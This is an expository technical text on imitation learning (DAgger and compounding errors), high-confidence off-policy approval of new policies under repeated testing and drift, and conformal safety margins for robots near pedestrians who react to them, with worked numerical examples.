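*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects the expert's advice in the states the learner reaches.

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
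2. Run that policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data and train a new policy on all of it.
5. Repeat from step 2 several times, then return the policy that does best in validation.

The cart now gets advice about the edge of the path. Suppose ε is the learner's error rate on the states it visits, and the expert could always undo a single wrong action at an extra cost of at most u. Then the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. If the driver can always bring the cart back at a cost of three steps, the extra cost for ε = 0.001 and T = 100 is at most 0.3.

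Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human expert steered a kart around a track floating in space, and the learner was a linear controller that steered using a 25 × 19-pixel image. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were very similar and showed little about how to recover from mistakes. DAgger added one lap, about 1,000 data points, per round. Its policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds, and never did after 15. The policy trained with SMILe, an earlier method from Ross and Bagnell, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

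The expert in Super Mario Bros. was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. Cloned policies often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching one. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger collected 5,000 new data points per round. Its policy travelled 2,980 units on average when the learner had sole control after the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round.

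The gain was smaller in a third test, reading handwritten words letter by letter, where each prediction affects only a small part of the learner's next input. Behaviour cloning got 83.6% of characters right and DAgger 85.5%.

### A certificate for the average of past policies

DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning, the study of algorithms that choose a new policy each round and then see its loss. Let ℓᵢ(π) be the average loss per step of policy π on the states that the i-th policy visits. A no-regret algorithm produces policies π₁, …, π_N for which

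(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π) + γ_N,

where γ_N shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. The left-hand side averages each policy's loss on its own states, which behaviour cloning never measures. The first term on the right is the loss of the best single policy on the pooled states. Retraining on all the data has this property if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount.

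The operator sees only a sample of runs, so the certificate also needs a margin for chance. Each policy depends on earlier runs, but it is fixed before its own runs begin. The gap between its expected and observed loss on a run is therefore a martingale difference, and Azuma–Hoeffding applies. With m runs for each of N policies and losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average true loss of the N policies ≤ average observed loss + √(ln(1/δ)/(2mN)).

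Ross and colleagues use a looser bound on the range of the terms, which doubles the margin. Each term covers a whole run, so the bound holds even if steps within a run depend on each other, provided that every run starts afresh. With 20 policies and 50 runs each, the margin is again 3.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. Estimating the total cost of a 100-step trip to within one step requires a margin of 1 percentage point, which takes 14,979 runs and about 1.5 million answers from the expert.

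The bound covers the average risk of the policies that have already run. Ross and colleagues note that an operator can deploy a policy whose expected loss is exactly this average by picking one of the N policies at random for each episode. If the operator instead picks once and keeps that policy, the certificate holds only on average over the random choice of policy.

At least one policy in the sequence must be as good as the average, but the bound does not show which one. Finding it is the selection problem again. With 20 candidates, each needs 597 clean runs instead of 299 to support the claim that its harm rate is at most 1%.

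The last policy may be much worse than the average. If 19 policies never do harm and the twentieth does harm in 20% of its runs, the average is 1%. In general, any one of N policies can have a harm rate of up to Nα if their average is bounded by α. The average also doesn't include the next policy, which the developer trains on all the runs so far.

The operator can certify the last policy alone by freezing it and collecting 299 new clean runs. But if the developer then trains on those runs, the certificate does not cover the resulting policy. If an agent never stops learning, a certificate of this kind always applies to its previous version.

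### Why the last policy may be the worst

Operators often deploy the last policy anyway, since it has learned from the most data. This would be sensible if the data were i.i.d., but Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, construct a two-step problem in which a generalisation of DAgger makes every new policy worse than the one before.

A policy in this problem is a single number x, which the agent uses as its action at both steps. The first action moves the agent from position 0 to position 10x. At the second step, the expert advises an action equal to the current position, and the cost is the squared gap between the expert's action and the agent's, (10x − x)² = 81x². The policy x = 0 has zero cost.

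Suppose a small error makes the agent start with x = 1. It reaches position 10, so the expert recommends 10 and retraining gives x = 10. That policy takes the agent to position 100. The average of the advice so far is 55, so the third policy has x = 55, and the fourth has x = 220. The cost has risen from 81 to about 3.9 million. Each retraining fits the positions that earlier policies reached, but the new policy moves the agent somewhere else. DAgger proper would also count the expert's advice at the first step, and its policies would still diverge, with x = 1, 5, 15, 35.

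The no-regret guarantee still holds in this example, but it is not useful because no single x can fit recommendations of 10, 100 and 550, so even the best policy on the pooled states has a very large loss.

Whether this happens depends on a stability constant, θ, which measures how strongly a change of policy shifts the training problem relative to how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. In the example, θ is 10. If θ is below 1, Cheng and Boots prove that the last policy's excess loss after N rounds shrinks at least as fast as N^(2θ−2), apart from sampling error. At θ = 0.5, doubling the number of rounds halves this bound, but at θ = 0.9, halving it takes 32 times as many rounds. If θ is above 1, the policies can diverge. Like the mixing time, θ is a property of the problem that an operator will seldom know.

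Cheng and Boots also propose a fix, giving the expert's original demonstrations a permanent extra weight λ in training. Any λ above θ − 1 makes the sequence converge, so the example needs a weight above 9. However, the bound on the remaining error can then be up to 1 + λ times as large.

### Limits for every algorithm

DAgger's linear bound depends on u, the extra loss from recovering from one mistake. If even the expert cannot recover, u is as large as T and the bound is again quadratic in T.

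No algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in general. For problems with S states, T steps and N demonstrations, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues prove that in some environment every algorithm does worse than the expert by at least the order of ST²/N in expectation, even if it can query the expert while it acts, as DAgger does. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, explain that at each step the learner has a chance of about S/N of needing an expert action it has never seen. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is then about St/N, and summing this over T steps gives the quadratic growth. Behaviour cloning achieves the same order when the expert is deterministic, so DAgger's queries don't improve the order in the worst case.

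A learner that knows how the environment responds to its actions can plan its way back, which reduces T² to T^1.5. The 2021 paper shows that no algorithm can improve on this exponent in general. With 100 states and trips of 100 steps, and ignoring constants, keeping the extra cost to 1 takes about a million demonstrations without this knowledge and 100,000 with it.

Many practical problems are easier than these worst cases. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that error grew strongly with the number of steps under behaviour cloning and less under DAgger, probably because the learner could recover from its mistakes. Earlier experiments had found little growth on similar tasks where the policy class contained the expert's policy. The paper therefore suggests that the main cause of the growth is a policy class that cannot represent the expert, rather than too few demonstrations.

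### Steering angles and other continuous actions

A learner almost never reproduces a steering angle exactly, so its probability of disagreeing with the expert is 1 and the T²ε bound is useless. The test of whole trips fails for the same reason. A tester has to measure the distance between the learner's action and the expert's instead. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small distances can grow exponentially.

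Their main result concerns stable environments, where the effect of a disturbance fades both under the expert's control and when the agent does nothing. It applies to any method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth, deterministic policy, or one with the same random noise in every state. For each such method, there is a problem where the policy's error in use over T steps is about 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to constants and a cap. This factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. If the environment may be unstable without control and has enough dimensions, the factor is 2^T for any kind of policy.

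The proof uses two environments that look identical in the demonstrations because the expert never strays in one particular direction. Let a be the strength of the learner's reaction to a deviation in that direction. In one version of the construction, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.5 + a in the first environment and by a − 0.875 in the second. The deviation fades in the first only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in the second only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value of a works in both. An agent that did nothing would be stable in both, but it would not be copying the expert in the directions that the demonstrations cover.

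In simulations of a problem built this way, the cloned policy's loss on held-out expert data fell during training while its deviation in use grew. Random actions did better than the cloned policy. Selecting the version with the lowest validation loss would have been a poor choice. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, finds a related problem in robots whose motors follow commanded positions. The bound on failure multiplies the validation loss by a factor that depends on the controller's stiffness and damping, so ranking controller settings by validation loss alone can put them in the wrong order.

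Some conditions prevent exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the learned policy itself keeps the environment stable, the error grows by at most a factor that does not depend on T. For example, if a disturbance shrinks by 10% at every step and the policy's action changes no faster than the state, the factor is 30. But checking this stability condition requires knowledge of the environment. Behaviour cloning also avoids exponential growth if the expert's control is stabilising and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual route. A developer might achieve this spread by adding noise to the expert's actions.

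Another option is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that chunking and exploratory demonstrations each avoid exponential growth in error, in different regimes, and traces both benefits to stability. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that predicting each action from an earlier state reduces compounding as much as chunking does, so making fewer decisions per trip may not be why chunking works.

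### Letting an unready learner act

DAgger collects its data by running policies that are not yet good, and the first ones are usually the worst. A fall is harmless in a racing game, but a real cart driven by such a policy could hit someone.

The original algorithm allows the expert to take each action with some probability β during data collection. This makes the runs safer, but the states visited are no longer those the learner would reach on its own. Ross and colleagues' correction for this difference grows with Tβ and becomes uninformative once β exceeds 1/T. On a 100-step trip, the guarantee is therefore uninformative for any round in which the expert takes more than one action in a hundred. DAgger's full guarantee still holds because the expert's share of the actions falls towards zero in later rounds, when the learner drives alone.

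*TubeDAgger* (2025) describes SafeDAgger, which lets the learner act only when a second model predicts that the learner's action will be close to the expert's. This should prevent many accidents, but the second model is also trained on past states and may be wrong in new ones. Even actions close to the expert's may be unsafe, since small deviations can grow. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a model of task progress to detect likely failures and hands control to a human when it does.

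In human-gated DAgger, the expert watches and takes over when the situation looks unsafe. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), such methods tend to do well in experiments, but long takeovers can move the system far from the states the policy would visit.

Takeovers also affect what a tester can certify. Suppose a fixed policy drives the cart on 1,000 independent supervised trips with no accidents, and the human takes over on 50 of them. The tester can use the clean-record formula to certify an accident rate of at most 0.30%, but only for the cart and the human together. Supervision doesn't change a trip until the human takes over, and after that nobody knows how the trip would have ended without the takeover. To certify the cart alone, the tester has to count all 50 takeovers as possible accidents. The bound is then 5% plus Hoeffding's margin of 3.9 points, or 8.9%. A cautious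 human who steps in early makes the trips safer but raises this bound.

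## Approving a new policy from records of an old one

DAgger collects data on a policy's behavior by running it, and its early policies are often unsafe. A hospital that wants to change how a device calculates insulin doses cannot try every new rule on patients, but it has records of how the current rule has worked. If the current rule chooses partly at random and the records include the probabilities, the hospital can estimate how a new rule would perform before anyone uses it. High-confidence policy improvement uses such estimates in an approval procedure with a known failure probability. The guarantee covers one approval in an unchanging environment, and it weakens when a developer repeats the procedure or the environment changes.

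### Reweighting whole episodes

An episode is one complete run, such as a day of treatment. Its probability is a product of the policy's probabilities for each action and the environment's probabilities for what follows. A change of policy alters only the first kind of factor, so the environment's factors cancel in the ratio of the episode's new probability to its old one:

w = [π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T)/π_old(a_T|s_T)].

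Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action, and w is the episode's importance weight. If R is the episode's score, the average of wR over old episodes has the same expected value as the average of R under the new policy.

Because the weight covers the whole episode, the steps within it may depend on one another in any way. But the episodes must be independent of each other and come from the same environment. The old policy must also give a nonzero probability to every action that the new one might take.

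Doses that the new rule would give but the old rule never gave add nothing to the estimate of the new rule's average score. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, point out that the estimate is then too low. That is cautious for their scores, which run from 0 to 1 with higher being better. If the tester averages harm instead, the same gap makes the new rule look safer than it is. A tester should therefore score harmless episodes 1 and harmful ones 0, and bound the average from below.

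### How fast the weights grow

Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and the new policy always takes the first. The ratio at each step is 2 if the old policy took the first action and 0 otherwise. Over 10 steps, an average of one old episode in 1,024 matches the new policy throughout and gets a weight of 1,024. All others get 0. With 1,000 old episodes, there is a 38% chance that none matches, in which case the record contains no evidence about the new policy. With 20 steps, only about one episode in a million matches.

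A smaller change in policy helps, but only in short episodes. If the new policy takes the first action 60% of the time, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step. It is 1.48 after 10 steps and about 51 after 100. A common approximation to the effective sample size is the number of episodes divided by this average, which gives about 20 for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

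The tester also needs a finite-sample bound that copes with occasional huge weights. The same three researchers published one in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). It caps each weighted score at a number c, which can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also valid for the true one. With n episodes, the margin is

√(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the capped scores. The tester must choose c on separate data, for which they set aside a twentieth of the episodes.

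For the 60% policy over 10 steps, this bound needs about 45,000 harmless old episodes to support a harm rate of at most 1%. Running the new policy itself would take 299 clean episodes. A clean record allows a cheaper argument, because no weight can exceed 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, so the new harm rate is at most 6.2 times the old one. About 1,850 clean old episodes are then enough. Over 100 steps, however, the largest weight is 83 million and the argument is useless.

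Another approach is to estimate the environment's transition probabilities and calculate the new policy's performance from them. Karabag and Topcu (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dependent Samples*, show that the number of episodes this requires grows polynomially with the effective length of an episode, while their bound for importance weighting grows exponentially. Their method requires finitely many states and actions, and old records that cover the states and actions the new policy often uses.

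Approving a new policy from old records also requires dealing with the bias that affects bandit averages. If an agent leaves a state with probability 0.3 at each step and never returns, the estimate of that probability from one episode averages 0.52. Karabag and Topcu handle this with a bound that allows the number of visits to depend on the outcomes. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) avoids some of the uncertainty by making the new policy copy the old one wherever records are scarce.

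### Search on one part, test on the other

Thomas and colleagues' approval procedure has four steps.

1. Put a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search the training set for one candidate policy that should perform well and pass the test.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance from the test set.
4. Release the candidate if the bound reaches the baseline. Otherwise keep the old policy.

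The split prevents the selection error that Seldin's archers illustrate, because the test set is not used to choose the candidate. With the capped bound, the procedure has at most a δ probability of releasing a policy that performs below the baseline. The baseline is usually the old policy's performance, so "safe" means only "no worse than before". To certify a harm rate of at most 1%, the tester would set the baseline at 99% harmless episodes.

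Thomas and colleagues tested the procedure on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With the capped bound, the procedure approved an improved policy after 900 episodes, or after 400 when they used cross-validation to prevent overfitting in the search. A version that repeats the procedure as data arrive needed as few as 50 episodes with a bootstrap bound, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data and has only approximate coverage. On Mountain Car, this version wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, against the 5% allowed. It made no errors on a marketing problem, but they ran only ten trials of each variant, so the result is compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

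Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the procedure to harms that differ from the main objective. They call such algorithms "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and the designer must build an algorithm a for which

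P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the random data set. The condition applies to the algorithm's choice of policy, so it already allows for the search.

Their medical example used a detailed simulator of type 1 diabetes. A policy calculated the insulin dose before each meal, an episode was one day, and g measured any increase in low blood sugar compared with the initial treatment. A standard learning algorithm often proposed treatments that increased low blood sugar, although its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. By the clean-record formula, 200 trials without an error support an error rate of at most 1.5%.

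The failure probability limits how often the procedure approves a bad candidate, which differs from the share of approved policies that are bad. If the failure probability is 5% and 95 of 100 candidates are worse than the baseline, the procedure may approve nearly five of those 95 on average, and at most five good ones.

### Twenty approvals

Suppose a developer improves a system every month and tests each new candidate on new episodes with δ = 0.05. Because the episodes are new, each test approves a bad candidate with probability at most 5%, whatever happened in earlier rounds. But the risk accumulates over rounds. After 20 rounds, the chance of at least one false approval can reach 64%, the same as for 20 candidates tested side by side.

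The original paper understated this problem, giving a limit of 2δ on the chance of error over any number of rounds. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the limit to kδ for k rounds. For 20 rounds at δ = 5%, this raises the limit from 10% to 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The count has to include rounds that end in rejection, because those tests could also have gone wrong.

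Dividing δ by 20 (a union bound) restores the guarantee here too. If the number of rounds is unknown, the developer can use δ/(j(j + 1)) in round j, since these values add up to at most δ however long the process runs. At a risk level of 1%, the developer would then need 900 runs of the candidate itself without a failure in round 20, instead of the 597 that δ/20 requires.

A union bound works even when the tests share data, but each test must be valid for its own candidate, and it is not if the test episodes have influenced that candidate. Suppose each episode involves one choice between two doses, the old policy chooses by coin toss, and 5% of 1,000 test episodes end in harm. A developer who studies these episodes could build a candidate that repeats the recorded dose for the exact blood readings in every harmless episode, avoids it for those in every harmful one, and otherwise tosses a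 coin. Each harmless episode then gets a weight of 2, and the estimated share of harmless episodes is 190%. The candidate passes easily, but future patients will almost never have those readings, so it still harms about 5% of them. Dividing δ by 20, or even by a million, would not prevent this approval.

Reusing test data is less damaging if the developer learns only whether each candidate passed. Twenty pass-or-fail results can lead to about a million possible candidates, and a union bound can cover all of them. The table compares the test data needed for an overall failure probability of 5%, using the capped bound with the same variance and cap throughout.

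| Use of test data | δ for each test | Total test episodes, relative to one approval |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 5% | 1 |
| 20 candidates fixed before anyone uses the test set | 0.25% | 1.8 |
| 20 candidates, a new test set for each | 0.25% | 36 |
| 20 candidates, one test set, only pass or fail revealed | 0.000005% | 4.8 |

Strictly guarding one test set can therefore take less data than collecting a new one every round. Thomas and colleagues' incremental algorithm, Daedalus, discards the test episodes after each approval, but they recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps them. They argue informally that old test episodes have little influence on later candidates and that the capped bound is conservative enough to outweigh the error from reusing them. Their low error rates come from Daedalus2 and support this argument for the problems they tried, but the proof doesn't cover Daedalus2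 after its first change of policy.

Sequential bounds are another remedy. For one fixed candidate, a confidence sequence lets the developer retest after every new episode without dividing δ among the tests. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2026) gives a bound that holds simultaneously for every round and every policy in a class, so the developer can search and certify on the same data. Earlier bounds of this type assumed that a single policy had collected all the data, but this one allows each data-collecting policy to depend on everything before it.

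They replace a weighted gain x by ln(1 + λx)/λ, which grows slowly when x is large. With λ = 0.01, a gain of 1 from an action that the old policy took one time in 1,000 counts as 240 instead of 1,000. The bound then adds a penalty of

(KL + ln(1/δ))/(λn),

where n is the number of recorded decisions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the developer has moved from a starting distribution over policies. With KL = 5, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 decisions, the penalty is 0.8 percentage points.

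The method applies only when each case involves a single decision that doesn't affect later cases, as in choosing an advertisement, so it never multiplies weights over steps. Haddouche and Sakhi can also drop the assumption that cases come from one fixed distribution, but no bound from past data can cover future cases if cases may change arbitrarily.

Classical safe policy improvement uses stored data and a table of states. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) instead has the agent learn a model of its environment as it acts. Each update keeps the probability of every action between 2 − C and C times its previous value, with C between 1 and 2. Setting C = 1.2 gives the ratios of 0.8 and 1.2 from the earlier example. On a benchmark of 57 Atari games, the method matched or beat strong alternatives. But the theorem that every update improves the policy assumes finitely many states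 and exact averages, so it does not show how often an update based on finite data will make the policy worse.

### Environments that drift

The split-and-test procedure also assumes that future episodes come from the same environment as the recorded ones. If a policy's harm rate has risen steadily from 0 to 2% over the recorded period, its average is 1%, but the next patient faces a risk of 2%.

Limiting how much the environment can change per episode is not enough to give a useful forecast. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, prove that a policy's return can change per episode by as much as

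γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)² + ε_R/(1 − γ),

where ε_P and ε_R limit the changes in transition probabilities and average rewards, γ is the discount factor, and rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, ε_P = 0.001 and unchanged rewards, this is 9.9 per episode. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so after about 20 episodes the bound rules out nothing.

They assume instead that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend, which a fixed set of curves can describe, plus independent noise. The agent's actions must not affect the trend, and there may be no sudden jumps. Their algorithm, SPIN, forecasts performance as follows:

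1. Use importance weights to estimate how the candidate would have performed in each past episode.
2. Fit a trend to these estimates and extend it into the future.
3. Keep the fitted trend, flip the sign of each leftover error at random, and fit again. Many repetitions of this "wild bootstrap" show how uncertain the forecast is.
4. Do the same for the old policy, whose future performance is also unknown.
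5. Release the candidate only if its lower bound is above the old policy's upper bound, each at half the allowed failure probability.

SPIN was tested on a simulated recommender system in which the user's interests changed with the seasons. The table shows how often each method violated the safety condition, against a target of 5%. Speed 0 means no drift.

| Method | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
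|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split and test, assuming no drift | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The stationary method did worst under the slowest drift. Faster drift made its estimates more variable and its intervals wider, so it approved fewer changes. Ignoring slow drift may therefore be riskier than ignoring fast drift. SPIN stayed near the target but exceeded it at the two higher drift speeds. Without drift, SPIN was safe but gained less than the stationary method.

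SPIN's coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many episodes, and it requires the episodes to be independent. Episodes in the algorithm's own loop are dependent because earlier ones determine which policy collects later ones. SPIN also reuses its test data, which Chandak and colleagues acknowledge, but they argue from their experiments that the effect can be negligible compared with the error from ignoring drift.

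### Environments that the agent changes

SPIN's forecast can mislead when the agent's own behaviour causes the drift. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar et al., 2022) describes a robot that earns 8 a day by walking or 10 by running, but running wears out its motors. Suppose each day of running lowers both rewards by 1%. Running still earns more than walking on any given day, so a method that attributes the decline to outside causes will keep choosing it. After 23 days of running, the robot earns less per day by running than it would have if it had walked from the start.

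The OPEN method assumes that a policy's performance in the next episode may depend on its performance in the current one and on which policy the agent uses now, but always by the same rule. If an old policy mostly walked, its records show how performance changes under walking, but the developer needs to know how it would change under running. OPEN therefore weights the current episode to correct for the wear that the old policy caused, and the next episode to correct for how the old policy acted in it. OPEN multiplies the two weights, so a ratio of 2 at each of 10 steps in both episodes gives a weight of 1,048,576.

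OPEN then uses regression to estimate how each episode's performance depends on that of the episode before. The regression's inputs are noisy estimates, and noise in an input makes its effect look weaker than it is, even with unlimited data. OPEN reduces the noise by first predicting each estimate from the previous one, whose value is uncorrelated with the current estimate's error. It also weights the regression errors instead of the outcomes, which keeps a few very large weights from producing extreme targets.

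The researchers compared OPEN with other estimators on four simulated problems, running 30 trials at each speed of environmental change. The problems were the robot, a Mountain Car whose engine wears out, diabetes treatment with outside drift, and air ambulances that face both wear and changing demand. The estimator that assumes a constant environment became more biased as the environment changed faster. OPEN's predictions were often much better, though their variance could be high when the environment changed quickly.

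These experiments measured prediction error, so they give no rate of false approvals for either method. If the relationships are linear, OPEN's estimates converge to the right values as the data grow, but they have no confidence bound for a finite record. A developer can use OPEN to spot a policy that would wear out the robot, but not to certify with 95% confidence that a new policy won't.

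## Robots among people who react to them

The robot that wore out its own motors changed its environment over many days, but people react to a robot within seconds. A pedestrian steps aside for an approaching robot, and steps aside less if the robot leaves more room. Engineers can apply conformal prediction to recorded encounters to decide how much room a robot should leave. But the people in those encounters were reacting to the room the robot left at the time, and they behave differently when that changes.

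### Planning around a predicted path

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which it takes mainly from a 2023 paper by Lindemann and co-authors.

1. A model predicts the pedestrian's position at every step of an encounter.
2. For each recorded encounter, the engineer finds the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any step.
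3. The split conformal rule turns these errors into a radius r. With 99 encounters and a risk level of 10%, r is the 90th smallest error.
4. The robot plans a path that stays at least b + r from the predicted position at every step, where b is the smallest acceptable distance from a person.

If the pedestrian stays within r of the prediction throughout the encounter, the robot never comes closer than b to the pedestrian. The pedestrian stays within r with probability at least 90% if the new encounter is exchangeable with the recorded ones, even if the steps within an encounter depend on each other.

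An encounter is a "miss" if the pedestrian strays further than r from the prediction. A miss need not end in a collision, because the pedestrian may stray away from the robot.

### Why recalibration can overshoot

Suppose the model predicts that people walk straight on. Let Q(r) be the 90% quantile of the errors when the robot plans with radius r. This is the radius the robot needs while it is using r. People deviate less when they have more room, so Q falls as r grows. Take two cases, in metres:

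- a mild response, Q(r) = 1.5 − 0.5r
- a strong response, Q(r) = 2 − r

A radius of 1 metre is exactly right in both cases, because Q(1) = 1. An engineer who doesn't know this starts at 1.6 metres, records many encounters, sets the radius to the observed quantile, and repeats. The table assumes unlimited data and errors spread evenly between 0 and Q(r)/0.9.

| Round | Mild: radius used | Mild: radius needed | Mild: misses | Strong: radius used | Strong: radius needed | Strong: misses |
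|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.70 | 0% | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.15 | 45% | 0.40 | 1.60 | 78% |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.93 | 0% | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.93 | 1.04 | 20% | 0.40 | 1.60 | 78% |

With the mild response, the radius settles at 1 metre, but the first recalibration raises the miss rate from 0 to 45%, against a target of 10%. With the strong response, the radius alternates forever. If Q were any steeper, the swings would grow. More data would not help, because the example has no sampling error.

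The engineer can damp the swings by moving the radius only a fraction w of the way to the new quantile. Each round then multiplies the radius's distance from 1 metre by 1 − w(1 + s), where s is the steepness of the response (0.5 or 1 here). With w = 0.5 and the strong response (s = 1), the radius reaches 1 metre in one round. With w = 0.9, the radius settles only if s is below about 1.22.

### Searching for a stable radius

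Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, use damped recalibration of this kind. They look for a radius that recalibration leaves unchanged after people have reacted to it, like the 1 metre in the example. One constant in their theorem limits how much the distribution of paths changes per unit of change in the radius, and another limits how much the radius changes per unit of change in that distribution. If the product of these constants is below 1, repeated recalibration converges to a unique stable radius. The safety guarantee holds only at that radius, so the engineer has no guarantee during the earlier rounds.

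The method was tested on simulated vehicles that cross each other's paths. With two vehicles and a target of at most 15% misses, the first round used no margin, and 42.5% of runs ended in a collision. The first calibrated radius reduced collisions to 0 and misses to 0.2%. The second overcorrected, with 6.5% collisions and 16.6% misses. By the fourth round, collisions were at 0.5% and misses at about 12%. Starting without a margin is acceptable in a simulator but not among real pedestrians.

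Calibrating only once was too cautious with two vehicles. Only 0.3% of cases were misses, but the vehicles sometimes blocked each other, and 90.5% of runs succeeded, compared with 96.5% for the iterative method. With three vehicles that all used conformal margins and a target miss rate of 10%, calibrating once led to 40.4% misses. The iterative method had 11.03%, slightly above the target, and a version that also retrained the prediction model had 7.1%. An outdated calibration therefore does not always err on the safe side.

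When Binny and Dixit let the three-vehicle procedure run past its stopping point, the radii began to change again, especially with little damping. They conclude that the stable point is itself unstable. Two similar radii in a row are therefore weak evidence that the process has settled.

The theorem's condition is also harder to meet than it looks. Binny and Dixit argue that the second constant is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but they measure changes in the distribution by the average distance that probability moves. Suppose 90% of encounters have an error of 0.2 metres and 10% have an error of 2 metres. If one encounter in a thousand switches from the first group to the second, that average distance is only 1.8 millimetres, but the 90% quantile jumps from 0.2 to 2 metres. The constant must then be at least 1,000. People who either wait or cross could easily produce errors of this kind.

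### Enlarging the radius before the policy changes

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aim for a guarantee in every round, including the early ones. They use adversarially robust conformal prediction, which keeps a conformal guarantee valid when an adversary can alter each case by a limited amount. They treat the effect of changing the policy as that alteration. Their method works in "episodes", each a batch of encounters under one policy rather than a single run.

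1. Start with a radius known to be safe, usually a very large one, and run the resulting policy n times.
2. Compute q, a quantile of the observed errors, at the stricter level that a high-probability guarantee requires (93.9% for n = 1,000, α = 10% and δ = 5%).
3. Limit the effect of the next policy change. If the robot's controls change by at most d at every step, the same pedestrian's path is assumed to move by at most βd, where β is a sensitivity constant. No error can then grow by more than βd.
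4. Choose a new radius r′ that is at least q + βd, plan with it, and return to step 2.

The difficulty in step 4 is that d depends on the new plan, which depends on r′. The engineer can search for a suitable r′ numerically. Alternatively, if the plan's controls change by at most L per unit of radius, the engineer can set κ = βL and solve r′ = q + κ|r′ − r|:

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r, and r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r.

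In the mild example, κ is 0.5. After the first round at 1.6 metres, q is 0.7, so the formula gives (0.7 + 0.8)/1.5 = 1 metre, exactly the radius needed. Plain recalibration would have used 0.7 metres and missed 45% of the time. If people respond less than κ allows, the new radius is larger than necessary and shrinks over several rounds.

The second formula requires κ to be below 1. Otherwise each extra metre of radius needs at least another metre of allowance, so no radius is ever large enough. The guarantee also assumes that the planner can find a path outside the enlarged radius. The guarantee covers one policy change at a time, so the failure probabilities accumulate over rounds, as they do for a developer who approves a new policy every month.

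Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the radius converges if κ is below 1/3. If the calibration error is at most C in every round, the radius ends up within C/(1 − 3κ) of the stable value, or within 10C for κ = 0.3. The limit is 1/3 because the proof treats growing and shrinking radii alike. Without sampling error, the formulas imply convergence for every κ below 1. A radius above the stable value then stays above it, and each round multiplies the excess by at most 2κ/(1 + κ).

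### How the methods compared in simulation

In the main experiment, a simulated car passes a pedestrian who backs away more strongly the closer the car comes. The prediction model does not include this reaction. With 1,000 runs per round and a target of at most 10% misses, the robust method shrank its radius to about 0.78 and met the target throughout.

The uncorrected method recalibrated every round but left out the allowance for the policy change. Its coverage fell to near zero in early rounds, so it missed in almost every encounter. Coverage recovered once the radius stopped changing. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54, and coverage was again near zero. These figures measure misses, not collisions.

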